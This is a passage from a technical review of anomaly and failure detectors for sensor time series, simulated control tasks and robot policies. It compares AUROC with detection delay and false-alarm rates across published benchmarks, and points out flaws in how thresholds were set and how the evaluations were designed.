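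The variants replace the projection with an isolation forest or a one-class support vector machine, two standard ways to learn the outline of a set of points. Gungor and colleagues report that the projection and support-vector versions did better than the other detectors on all three networks.

They did not isolate the cause, but the set-up suggests a plausible one. MSP uses only the probabilities of the known classes, which must add up to 1. Four of the 13 collections have four classes, so their classifiers learn only two. With two classes, the highest probability cannot fall below 0.5, and an unfamiliar recording that lies on one side of the boundary can easily get 0.99. The features contain information that those two probabilities omit.

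The paper's supporting evidence is weaker. With ordinary training, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the detector's AUROC was 0.885 for DFM, 0.710 for EBO and 0.690 for MDS, against 0.491 for MSP and 0.400 for ReAct. Gungor and colleagues take the higher correlations as a sign that distance- and density-based methods suit time series. But a high correlation means that a detector scores higher where its classifier is more accurate, which could be true even if all its scores are low. If each correlation was calculated from the 13 collections, the true value for ReAct could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8.

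The broader result is more certain. A detector near the top on ImageNet did badly on sensor recordings even when the metric was the same and delay and false alarms were not considered. MDS also models internal features, yet it scored close to chance on the near sets of ImageNet-1K, so it is hard to give a simple rule for which family to prefer.

### What separates TS-OOD from a control stream

The recordings in TS-OOD are time series, but the test treats them much like photographs. Each is a complete window with a single label, and the windows have no order. Half of the windows are novel, compared with about 0.07% in the previous section's plant, which has one thirty-minute fault a month. The AUPR figures that Gungor and colleagues also report would therefore drop sharply in that plant, even if the detector were just as good.

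There is no controller either, so nothing reacts to the novel input and changes what the detector sees next. Lead time is undefined because a new gesture does not lead to a breakdown. Detection delay is also undefined, because the novel class fills the whole recording and has no onset within it.

That last gap matters most for anyone who wants to use such a detector on a stream. An operator would slide a window along the signal and score it at each step. Just after a fault begins, the window holds almost entirely normal readings, and the abnormal share grows with each step. The timing of the alarm depends on how the detector scores these mixed windows, but Gungor and colleagues scored only windows that belonged wholly to one class. Two of the TS-OOD collections use recordings of 144 steps. At one sample a minute, a window of that length would not fill with abnormal readings until 2 hours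 and 24 minutes after onset.

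## Simulated control tasks: AUROC against detection time

Unlike the TS-OOD recordings, a simulated control task has a fault that starts at a known step and a controller that reacts to it. Researchers can compute AUROC and detection time on the same runs and check whether the detector with the higher AUROC also alarms sooner. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues did this with two main detectors on three standard tasks in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In Cartpole the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-link arm, and in Reacher it steers a jointed arm to a target.

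For most faults, the detector with the higher AUROC also raised an alarm sooner. But on one fault, one detector had an AUROC of 0.98 and almost never raised an alarm, while the other had an AUROC of 0.69 and raised one after 55 steps on average.

### Two detectors and their alarm rule

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns how a machine normally responds to its controller. Several neural networks each take the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ and predict a range of possible next states. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give, the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest prediction:

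$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $m$ runs over the networks and $k$ over the predictions drawn from each. If an arm swings further than its motor command should make it swing, the score is high, even if the arm ends up in a perfectly ordinary position.

DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced, has no model of the machine. It computes hundreds of statistics from a window of the last ten readings of each state variable, such as the median, the number of peaks, and the correlation between successive readings. A separate isolation forest for each variable scores these statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores. Each forest is a set of random trees that keep splitting the training windows at random values until each window stands alone. An unusual window takes few splits to separate, so a short path through the trees means a high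 score.

To turn scores into alarms, the researchers applied a CUSUM rule to each score's excess over its normal average, and called the resulting detectors PEDM+C and DEXTER+C. They aimed for a threshold at which 1% of fault-free episodes would trigger an alarm. With episodes of about 200 steps, that is one false alarm in roughly 20,000 steps, or about one every two weeks in a plant that makes a decision each minute. This is far stricter than flagging 5% of samples.

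A run with no alarm is given the full episode length as its detection time. A fault injected at step 150 leaves 50 steps for detection, but a miss enters the average as about 200, so misses greatly increase the reported times.

### Noise that changes only its correlation

Earlier tests in this field mostly added noise that was independent from step to step, or changed a constant such as gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that many real faults persist over time. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. They imitate this with autocorrelated noise, in which each value depends on an earlier one:

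$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous value carries over. A second version uses $Y_{t-2}$ instead, so that the correlation skips a step. The controller learns its task with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment, the noise becomes correlated but keeps the same magnitude, so a detector cannot identify the change from an increase in noise alone.

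There are three kinds of test. In ARTS the detector receives only the noise. In ARNO the noise distorts what the controller observes, like a faulty sensor, and in ARNS it disturbs the machine's actual state. ARNO and ARNS each come in three strengths, which cost the controller about 1%, 25% and 50% of its reward. The averages over all conditions are:

| Test | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM+C steps to alarm | DEXTER+C steps to alarm |
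|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 | 0.86 | 200 | 24 |
| ARNO | 0.59 | 0.83 | 140 | 39 |
| ARNS | 0.57 | 0.70 | 128 | 81 |

PEDM failed on ARTS because correlation in the noise doesn't change the size of its prediction errors. During training, the current noise value doesn't help predict the next one, so the model can do no better than predict the average, and its error is the size of the noise. That size stays the same when the correlation begins, so AUROC has to be near 0.5. PEDM did well on only one kind of correlated noise, the one-step version of ARNO on Reacher, where its AUROC averaged 0.84 and it raised an alarm after about 20 steps.

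Two changepoint detectors from statistics also did poorly. On Reacher their AUROC was about 0.51, and in the vast majority of cases they alarmed within the first few steps of an episode. Both look for a shift in the mean of a signal, which Nasvytis and colleagues suspect is especially hard to detect in a noisy system with many variables.

On correlated noise, AUROC was a good predictor of detection speed. Between PEDM+C and DEXTER+C, the detector with the higher AUROC was also the faster one in 27 of 32 conditions. The other five conditions were all on Reacher, and in each the two detection times differed by less than ten steps.

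Most of DEXTER's statistics turned out to be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 features per variable with two, the mean of the window and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others. On the ARNO and ARNS tests for Cartpole and Reacher, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 conditions and tied in one. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

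Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why DEEDEE's two features can detect correlated noise when neither explicitly measures correlation. Part of the reason is probably that averaging reduces independent errors much more than correlated ones. For independent noise, the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of one reading. With one-step correlation and $\phi = 0.95$, it is 0.92 times, so the window's mean strays almost three times as far. A detector that scores each step separately can't use this difference. The paper reports only AUROC, so it is unknown whether DEEDEE also raises alarms sooner. The paper's scores for DEXTER and PEDM in these 24 conditions are identical to those published in 2024, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

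### Four reversals in twenty conditions

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran the two detectors on five older kinds of fault: scaled actions, noisy actions, actions with a constant offset, changed body mass, and an outside force. Each fault had a minor and a severe version on both Cartpole and Reacher, for a total of 20 conditions. PEDM and DEXTER each had the higher AUROC in ten.

DEXTER+C was always faster when DEXTER had the higher AUROC, but when PEDM had the higher AUROC, PEDM+C was faster in six conditions and slower in four. The first four rows below show those four reversals, and the last two show conditions where AUROC and detection time agreed.

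| Condition | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM+C steps | DEXTER+C steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, minor action offset | 0.82 | 0.76 | 200.0 | 44.0 |
| Reacher, severe action scaling | 0.95 | 0.69 | 196.6 | 53.3 |
| Reacher, severe action offset | 0.98 | 0.66 | 192.3 | 65.6 |
| Reacher, severe force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 200.8 | 55.2 |
| Reacher, severe action noise | 0.99 | 0.62 | 52.7 | 129.9 |
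| Cartpole, severe force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200.0 |

The detector with the higher AUROC was therefore also the faster one in 16 of 20 conditions. In the other four, PEDM+C took close to the full length of the episode, so it missed the fault in nearly every run. Someone who chose a detector for Reacher by its AUROC on severe faults would pick PEDM for four of the five faults, and for three of those four it would hardly ever raise an alarm.

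### How an AUROC of 0.98 can produce no alarm

Nasvytis and colleagues compute AUROC from the raw scores, before applying the CUSUM rule. Unlike CUSUM, AUROC ignores the size of the scores and depends only on their order. Suppose the prediction error in normal operation is 1 on 98% of steps and 51 on the remaining 2%, perhaps when the arm changes direction abruptly, so that the average is 2. If the error is 1.5 at every step during a fault, each faulty step scores higher than 98% of normal steps, and AUROC is 0.98. But the CUSUM rule subtracts the normal average of 2 from each score, so every faulty step lowers the total by 0.5 until it reaches zero, where it stays, and the fault never triggers the alarm.

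A few very large errors would produce the published pattern, but it is unknown whether PEDM's errors on Reacher had such outliers. A simple remedy would be to limit or rank the scores before adding them up.

Another possible cause is that the published figure is the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC. The paper's appendix justifies this on the grounds that an operator could watch for unusually low scores as well as high ones. A published 0.98 may therefore be an AUROC of 0.02, which would mean that the fault made PEDM's errors smaller. The CUSUM rule reacts only to scores above the average, so it would miss such a fault.

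A separate problem is that the algorithm, as printed in the paper, resets negative totals to zero at test time but not when setting the threshold. If the scores in a fault-free episode deviate from the average by −3, −2, +2 and +2, the totals without the reset are −3, −5, −3 and −1, so the recorded maximum is the starting value of 0. With the reset, the totals are 0, 0, 2 and 4. A threshold set without the reset will be too low for a test that uses the reset, and more than 1% of fault-free episodes will trigger an alarm.

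If normal scores vary independently around a steady average, random-walk theory predicts that the false alarm rate roughly doubles, to about 2% of episodes. The effect is much worse if normal scores tend to rise during an episode. Without the reset, the total then falls through the first half and returns to about zero only by the end, so the threshold is set near zero. At test time, with the reset, the total starts rising from zero halfway through, and almost every normal run would trigger an alarm.

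A threshold that is too low makes alarms come earlier, so it can't explain why PEDM+C was late, but it may have made DEXTER+C look fast. In 16 of the 20 conditions, DEXTER+C took between 42 and 56 steps, whatever the fault, and it usually detected the minor version sooner than the severe one. A detector that responds to a fault should generally find a bigger one sooner. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to its need for a long window, but false alarms would also produce detection times that barely depend on the fault. The false alarm rates on fault-free test episodes would show which explanation is right, but they don't report them for either detector.

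### Comparing scores at the same point in a run

The AUROC figures from 2024 can also partly reflect elapsed time, because they compare scores before the onset with scores after it. If the onsets were spread evenly across the episode and the evaluator pooled the steps of all episodes, a detector that output only the step number would get an AUROC of about 0.83, even if no fault occurred. If every onset were at the same step, it would get 1.0.

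OOD-RL-Bench, the lunar-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, controls for this. It tests eight detectors on nine faults, each starting at step 166 of a 500-step episode. Each faulty run is paired with a clean run that has the same random seed. AUROC compares the faulty run's 334 scores from the onset onwards with the matched-time negatives, which are the clean run's scores from the same steps. A step counter produces the same numbers in both runs, so its matched-time AUROC is 0.5.

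The null baseline is a detector's AUROC in the earlier test on fault-free runs. It was 0.812 for the Lyapunov detector, which tracks how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart. With matched-time negatives, this detector's AUROC on faulty runs fell from 0.901 to 0.539. Five other detectors, including PEDM, had null baselines between 0.64 and 0.68. A density estimate had a null baseline of 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during a landing, which would make the detector look worse than it is.

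Subtracting the null baseline's excess over 0.5 from the raw AUROC can overcorrect when a fault is easy to detect. OOD-RL-Bench reports this adjusted figure as a diagnostic. For the Lyapunov detector it is 0.589, fairly close to the matched-time result. For PEDM, whose raw AUROC was 0.935, it is between 0.75 and 0.80, well below the matched-time 0.874. AUROC can't exceed 1, so drift can add little to the score when the fault is easy to detect, but the adjustment still subtracts the full excess. A perfect detector with a null baseline of 0.67 would get an adjusted score of only 0.83.

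Matched-time AUROC is a fairer test of whether a score responds to the fault, but it is further removed from operation, where there is no fault-free copy of the current run to compare against. If normal scores rise towards the end of a landing, a fixed threshold must be high enough for that phase, and the scores from an early fault may stay below it even when they are far above normal for that moment.

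### Delayed readings and selective faults

For seven of the nine faults, the best detector reached a matched-time AUROC of at least 0.869. Added noise, sensor dropout, and shuffled readings were almost perfectly detectable, at 0.998 or higher. Two faults were much harder:

- **Observation delay:** the recording shows each state several steps late, by up to ten steps at the highest severity. PEDM did best, with 0.697.
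- **Action-conditioned dynamics:** the lander's movements change in size, but only on steps when the controller fires the main engine. PEDM again did best, with 0.636.

A delayed reading was correct a moment ago, so it looks normal on its own, and a detector can find the fault only by comparing the reading with the latest action. The action-conditioned dynamics fault leaves most steps unchanged, so many samples labelled faulty are normal. AUROC on individual steps penalises a detector for giving those samples normal scores. An alarm needs only a few clear signs of the fault, so a detector with a low AUROC here may still give a useful warning.

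The warnings were also poor in this case. PEDM never alarmed in 20 runs with action-conditioned dynamics. CUSUM was the fastest detector on that fault, taking 146 steps on average. Its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms may well have had little to do with the fault.

### First by AUROC, last to alarm

Averaged over all nine faults, the order of the detectors changes greatly between AUROC and delay:

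| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Clean steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74% |
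| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 81% |

PEDM ranks first by AUROC and last by detection delay. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the lander began moving more than its commands should make it move, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The time-series detector, which computes statistics over a rolling window much as DEXTER does, had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

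Most of this comes from how the detectors' thresholds were set. For PEDM, Mittag and colleagues used the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. For most of the others they used a high percentile, which allows some false alarms. If that was the 99th percentile, a detector that could not detect the fault would still raise a flag about every 100 steps, provided its scores were independent, and would appear to detect faults faster than PEDM. The table therefore compares detectors with different false-alarm rates, and PEDM's last place is weak evidence of how fast it would be with a looser threshold. Without PEDM, the rank correlation between AUROC and speed rises to 0.43.

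FPR95, in the last column, uses different thresholds from the delays, so it can't correct the comparison. It does show that a detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean steps. For an actuator that sticks, the density estimate had an AUROC of 0.919, but at the threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 51% of clean ones.

### The same false-alarm rate for every detector

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a later study by the same team, comes much closer to a fair comparison. The team tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including walking robots and a simple video game. They trained ten controllers per environment and chose the severity of each fault before running any detector. Nearly all the detectors flagged about 5% of clean steps; DEXTER+C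 flagged 4.2%.

Their own detector, ACTI, learns to predict each step forwards and backwards in time and compares how well the two predictions fit. It then measures how unusual the result is for that particular step of an episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. These are the results for eight of the detectors:

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |
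| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 131.8 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 38.9 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 182.5 |
| Density estimate | 0.715 | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 225.3 |

On these tasks, AUROC predicts detection speed well. Its rank correlation with speed across all 15 detectors is 0.80, and PEDM is third fastest. Some of the faults differed from those in OOD-RL-Bench, but this is unlikely to fully explain PEDM's improvement. All four faults in the main comparison also appeared in OOD-RL-Bench, where PEDM's average delay was at least 115 steps for every fault. The looser threshold is a more likely explanation.

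Detectors with almost the same AUROC could still differ greatly in detection time. DEXTER+C and the time-series detector were 0.002 apart in AUROC, but DEXTER+C took more than three times as long. It was also much slower than plain DEXTER, though that comparison is not quite even because DEXTER+C got its threshold from the highest total in each clean episode and plain DEXTER got its threshold from individual steps. The 2024 paper compared DEXTER+C only with PEDM+C, so it gave no evidence that the CUSUM rule itself saves time.

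The clearest example of a higher AUROC accompanying a longer delay is ACTI. When Mittag and colleagues averaged its score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone, its AUROC at medium severity rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but its delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Averaging removes random variation, which helps to separate normal from faulty steps, but just after a fault begins, most of the scores in the average still come from normal steps. A developer who tuned the window for AUROC alone would choose the slower version, because AUROC doesn't measure delay. The four extra steps may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

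By contrast, comparing each score with normal scores from the same step of the episode, rather than with all normal scores, improved both metrics. It raised AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the detection delay by 16 steps. This works for tasks with a fixed beginning, such as a landing or a batch of chemicals. The operation of a power station that has been running for months isn't divided into episodes, so its engineers would need to match scores some other way, such as by load or time since start-up.

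The backward prediction that gave ACTI its name was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and alarmed 2.2 steps sooner, and the paper recommends that version. In a pilot with one controller and ordinary AUROC, including the controller's action in the model seemed to add 0.09. The gain fell to 0.01 with ten controllers per environment and matched-time negatives. Because of score drift, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI but not DEXTER or DEXTER+C, could "detect" made-up faults on clean runs.

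The good agreement between AUROC and delay has two limits. First, a false-positive rate of 5% means 25 flagged steps in a clean 500-step episode, and PEDM's results in OOD-RL-Bench suggest that the ranking by speed can change at stricter thresholds. Second, the main comparison leaves out the hardest faults. The researchers could not set consistent severity levels for observation delay or action-conditioned dynamics in four of the six environments. ACTI reached only about 0.68 on observation delay in the two environments where they could test it, the lander and the video game, much like PEDM's earlier result. Results for action-conditioned dynamics were more mixed. ACTI reached about 0.90 in the video game, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot.

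### Delay without a failure to measure against

None of these studies reports lead time. They record the step at which a fault begins and the step at which the detector alarms, but not when the pole falls or the lander crashes. Many of the faults cannot cause such a failure, because the researchers introduce them by editing the recording of a finished run. This is true of five of the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench and three of the four in the six-environment comparison.

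It is therefore hard to tell from a delay in steps whether a warning came early enough to be useful. PEDM+C raised an alarm 1.1 steps after a severe force hit the cart, but by then it may have been too late to keep the pole from falling. DEXTER+C took 55 steps on Reacher, where a disturbed arm may miss its target without doing any damage. In the runs with live faults, the simulator could also log the step at which control is lost. Subtracting the alarm step from that step would give the lead time.

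## Robot policies: novelty is not the same as failure

Tests of robot policies record whether each run succeeded or failed, which the simulated control benchmarks did not. Researchers can therefore check separately whether a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs and whether it warns of runs that will fail. A detector can do one well and the other badly, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones.

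The policies in these tests mostly learn by imitation. A network trained on human demonstrations takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Most of these networks draw the movements at random from a learned distribution, so the same scene can lead to different actions and outcomes.

### Four kinds of run

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested detectors on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In one simulated task, Toolhang, a robot arm assembles a frame from several parts. The policy succeeded in 77% of 1,000 ordinary runs. In another 2,000 runs, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through, and 53% succeeded. These rates give the following counts:

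| Kind of run | Toolhang runs | Score that a novelty test rewards | Score that a failure test rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, fails | 940 | High | High |
| Novel, succeeds | 1,060 | High | Low |
| Familiar, fails | 230 | Low | High |
| Familiar, succeeds | 770 | Low | Low |

For the 43% of runs in the middle rows, a high score is right on one test and wrong on the other. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every run with a raised camera and no others, would have an AUROC of 1.0 for novelty. As a warning of failure, it would catch 80% of failed runs but also flag 58% of successful ones, for an AUROC of 0.61. A perfect failure detector would do about as badly on the novelty test, with an AUROC of 0.62.

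Real and simulated robots provide examples of all four kinds:

- **Novel, fails:** Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, had a robot fold a rope into a pretzel. In some runs they first twisted the rope about its own axis, so that it sprang back after the robot put it down. The first camera images looked normal, so a detector could not have noticed the change at the start.
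- **Novel, succeeds:** Xu and colleagues gave a robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, although it had trained only with white and gray ones. One policy still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs.
- **Familiar, fails:** In a simulated task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, the policy Römer and colleagues tested failed in 60% of 150 ordinary runs. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contacts, hidden objects and accumulating control errors as causes of such failures.
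- **Familiar, succeeds:** A robot that sorts two blocks into boxes succeeded in 89 of 100 ordinary runs.

### A novelty score for robot observations

Xu and colleagues call their method FAIL-Detect. It needs no failed runs, only successful ones. They compared several scores, and the one that did best, logpZO, uses a network $f$ that learns to turn observations into random noise. For a new observation $O$ (image features and joint positions), the network takes one step towards the noise, and the score is the squared length of the result:

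$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2.$$

Xu and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how improbable the observation is, but there is a simpler interpretation. The network can't determine in one step which noise sample is its target, so its best output is the average of the possible samples, which is zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar observation a score near zero, and a high score means that the network has failed to do so on an unfamiliar one. RND (random network distillation), another score in the comparison, is similar. One network has fixed random weights, a second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on familiar data, and the score is the difference between their outputs.

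### A threshold that changes during the run

A robot's scores, like the lunar lander's, vary during a normal run, so a constant threshold would not be sensitive enough at some moments. FAIL-Detect therefore uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for each moment, based only on successful runs.

The researchers split these runs into two groups. The first gives the average score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$ and a typical spread $w(t)$. For each run $i$ in the second group, they find the largest deviation from the average at any time, measured in units of the spread. In the form that Römer and colleagues give, the deviation and the threshold are

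$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|s_i(t) - \mu(t)|}{w(t)}, \qquad \tau_t = \mu(t) + k\,w(t).$$

The multiplier $k$ is set so that the wanted share of successful runs stays below the threshold throughout. Suppose the second group has 19 runs and the target is a 5% false-alarm rate. Then $k$ is the largest of the 19 deviations. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 20. Hence

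$$P(\text{a successful run ever triggers an alarm}) \leq 5\%.$$

The guarantee covers a whole run, so it holds even though successive readings within a run are correlated. It only requires the runs to be independent draws from the same distribution. A robot that repeats a two-minute task around the clock completes 720 runs a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate per run allows up to 36 false alarms a day.

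With $n$ runs in the second group, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. Xu and colleagues had 12 runs for one policy on the spill task, enough to guarantee 7.7% but not their target of 5%. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each real task, enough to guarantee 9.1%, but they averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot because five calibration runs were too few to support a 10% threshold.

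### Successful runs in new conditions

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures a detector catches, or how it treats successful runs in unfamiliar conditions. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set from ordinary runs worked well in simulation, even after the camera moved. But on the real robots, most detectors got worse in new conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but an operator can collect those runs only after discovering the change.

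Another option is to update the threshold during deployment. In simulation, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* kept false alarms at 8% to 9% of successful runs this way, while a fixed threshold produced between 8% and 23%. When several conditions changed together, the false alarm rate with updating still rose to between 19% and 37%. The updates have to use only successful runs. Failed runs have high scores that push up the threshold, and when the researchers included them, the share of failures detected fell from 94% to 29%.

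### Requiring a second sign of trouble

Römer and colleagues designed their detector, FIPER, to avoid flagging harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only when both the RND score for the robot's observations and the uncertainty in the policy's next movements are high.

To get the second score, they draw a batch of possible action sequences from the policy, divide the space around the robot's hand into cells, and compute the entropy of the predicted positions:

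$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. If half of the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the positions are far apart but fill only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they scatter evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. The score therefore stays low when a policy has two good options and rises when it has no clear plan.

FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 runs each, and two real-world tasks, with 20 runs each. Averaged over the tasks, it caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. When only one score had to exceed its threshold, the alarm caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both therefore removed most false alarms but missed about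 one failure in eleven.

Even so, 35% is far above the targeted 1% to 10%. These results use a simpler threshold, which limits the false-alarm rate at each step but does not guarantee a limit for the whole run. If each run had 20 independent steps with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 64% of successful runs would have at least one. With the conformal threshold described above, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs, which is still above the target. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to the unfamiliar conditions in their test.

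The rule requires both novelty and indecision, so it can also miss failures in familiar conditions and failures where the policy is decisive but wrong. STAC, a detector that compares the overlapping parts of a robot's successive plans, can miss similar failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore pairs it with a model that uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing.

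### Learning from failed runs

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a detector on both successful and failed runs of vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. Almost every new task is unfamiliar to such a model, so an alarm for novelty alone would sound constantly. SAFE is a small network that uses the model's internal features to estimate whether the current run is failing.

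The evaluation of SAFE covered ten long simulated tasks with 50 runs each, eight shorter ones with 100 runs each, and 13 tasks on a real robot arm with 60 runs each. Some tasks were held out of training. On the held-out tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.739 for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance. On the real arm, its AUROC was 0.868 for tasks in the training set but only 0.642 for held-out tasks.

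This is not a clean comparison with novelty detection, because Gu and colleagues also gave failed runs to the distance, RND and logpZO detectors. Those detectors scored each input by how much more it resembled past failures than past successes.

Elapsed time could also have distorted the results, as it did in the lunar-lander tests. In the ten long tasks, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds, so every failed run lasts the maximum time. A detector that only counted steps would have a perfect AUROC. Gu and colleagues prevented this by scoring every run at the step where the shortest run of the same task ended.

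For one model on those tasks, SAFE flagged about 40% of the failures after the first step, long before a human observer thought anything had gone wrong. The robot had barely moved, so the detector had probably learned which tasks or starting positions are difficult. That would help an operator decide whether to start a run, but it isn't evidence that SAFE detected a developing fault.

### Did the best detector warn first?

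None of the three studies tabulates AUROC and detection time for the same detectors. Gu and colleagues show detection time only as curves, and the other two report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. The closest test is the comparison by Römer and colleagues, averaged over their five tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum run length:

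| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 92% | 44% | 0.25 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 55% | 16% | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 52% | 17% | 0.42 |
| RND on observations alone | 0.67 | 89% | 55% | 0.18 |
| RND on actions | 0.62 | 43% | 20% | 0.34 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 99% | 76% | 0.09 |

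The most accurate detector was the fourth fastest, and the least accurate was the fastest. The rank correlation between accuracy and speed is −0.32. Detectors with higher false-alarm rates were faster, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between speed and false-alarm rate. The detection times therefore mostly reflect how readily each detector raises an alarm, and they can't show which would be fastest at the same false-alarm rate. They also leave out missed failures, which makes logpZO and STAC look better than they are.

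An early alarm can be useless for predicting failure. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to clusters of familiar ones. In a task where a robot pushes a chair under a table, it flagged all 20 runs immediately. Every run had an unusual starting position, so it detected novelty perfectly. But about two thirds of the runs succeeded, so its alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

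FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 with both of its time-varying thresholds. It raised the alarm after 47% of the maximum run length with the conformal threshold and after 30% with the simpler one. The simpler threshold also produced more than twice as many false alarms, a trade-off that balanced accuracy doesn't show.

A more accurate detector can be too slow to use. Xu and colleagues tested STAC on a task in which two simulated arms hand over a hammer while the camera moves. With its original constant threshold, STAC had an accuracy of 0.72, weighted by the share of successful runs, but it took 638 steps on average to raise an alarm, while a successful run took only 484. With a time-varying threshold, its weighted accuracy was 0.46, and it took 241 steps on average to raise an alarm.

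*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) comes closer to testing AUROC itself. On one group of simulated tasks, every monitor had an AUROC of 1.00, so AUROC could not rank them, but their alarm times differed. On that group and another, the faster monitor raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the simulator's recorded start of failure, compared with 7% to 21% for a slower one. Timing alone can't show whether such an alarm was a real forecast or a lucky false alarm.

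Some newer metrics add timing to AUROC. *ActProbe* (2026) calculates it from the first quarter of each run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the failure:

$$AUROC_{early} = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} TPR_{early}\; d(FPR).$$

This metric gives no credit for late alarms, but a warning a tenth of a second before the failure scores the same as one ten seconds before. It also averages over false-positive rates of up to 40%, most of which would be too high in practice.

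### The case for plain novelty alarms

Failed runs are hard to collect. Römer and colleagues point out that deliberately causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and Gu and colleagues needed 390 failures on their real arm. A novelty detector needs only successful runs, and *RAFAIL* (2026) adds that it usually requires little computation. RAFAIL keeps this advantage but detects unusual relationships between the objects in a task, so it can ignore irrelevant changes in the scene.

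Failures also differ from policy to policy. With the green towel, one policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs and another in 26. In the simulated tasks used for SAFE, one model tended to swing the arm into strange positions, while another froze or trembled. A detector trained on one model's failures may miss another's. Novelty detectors that use a policy's internal features also need retraining when the policy changes, but they don't need examples of new failures.

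A novelty alarm can be justified even if the run succeeds. Raising the camera in Toolhang increased the chance of failure from 23% to 47%, so a warning was reasonable in all 2,000 of those runs, including the 1,060 that succeeded. A detector that used only the camera position and output the exact failure risk for each position would have an AUROC of only 0.61 for predicting failure. The gap between that and a perfect score is partly due to chance. Xu and colleagues also found that successful real-robot runs in new conditions were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

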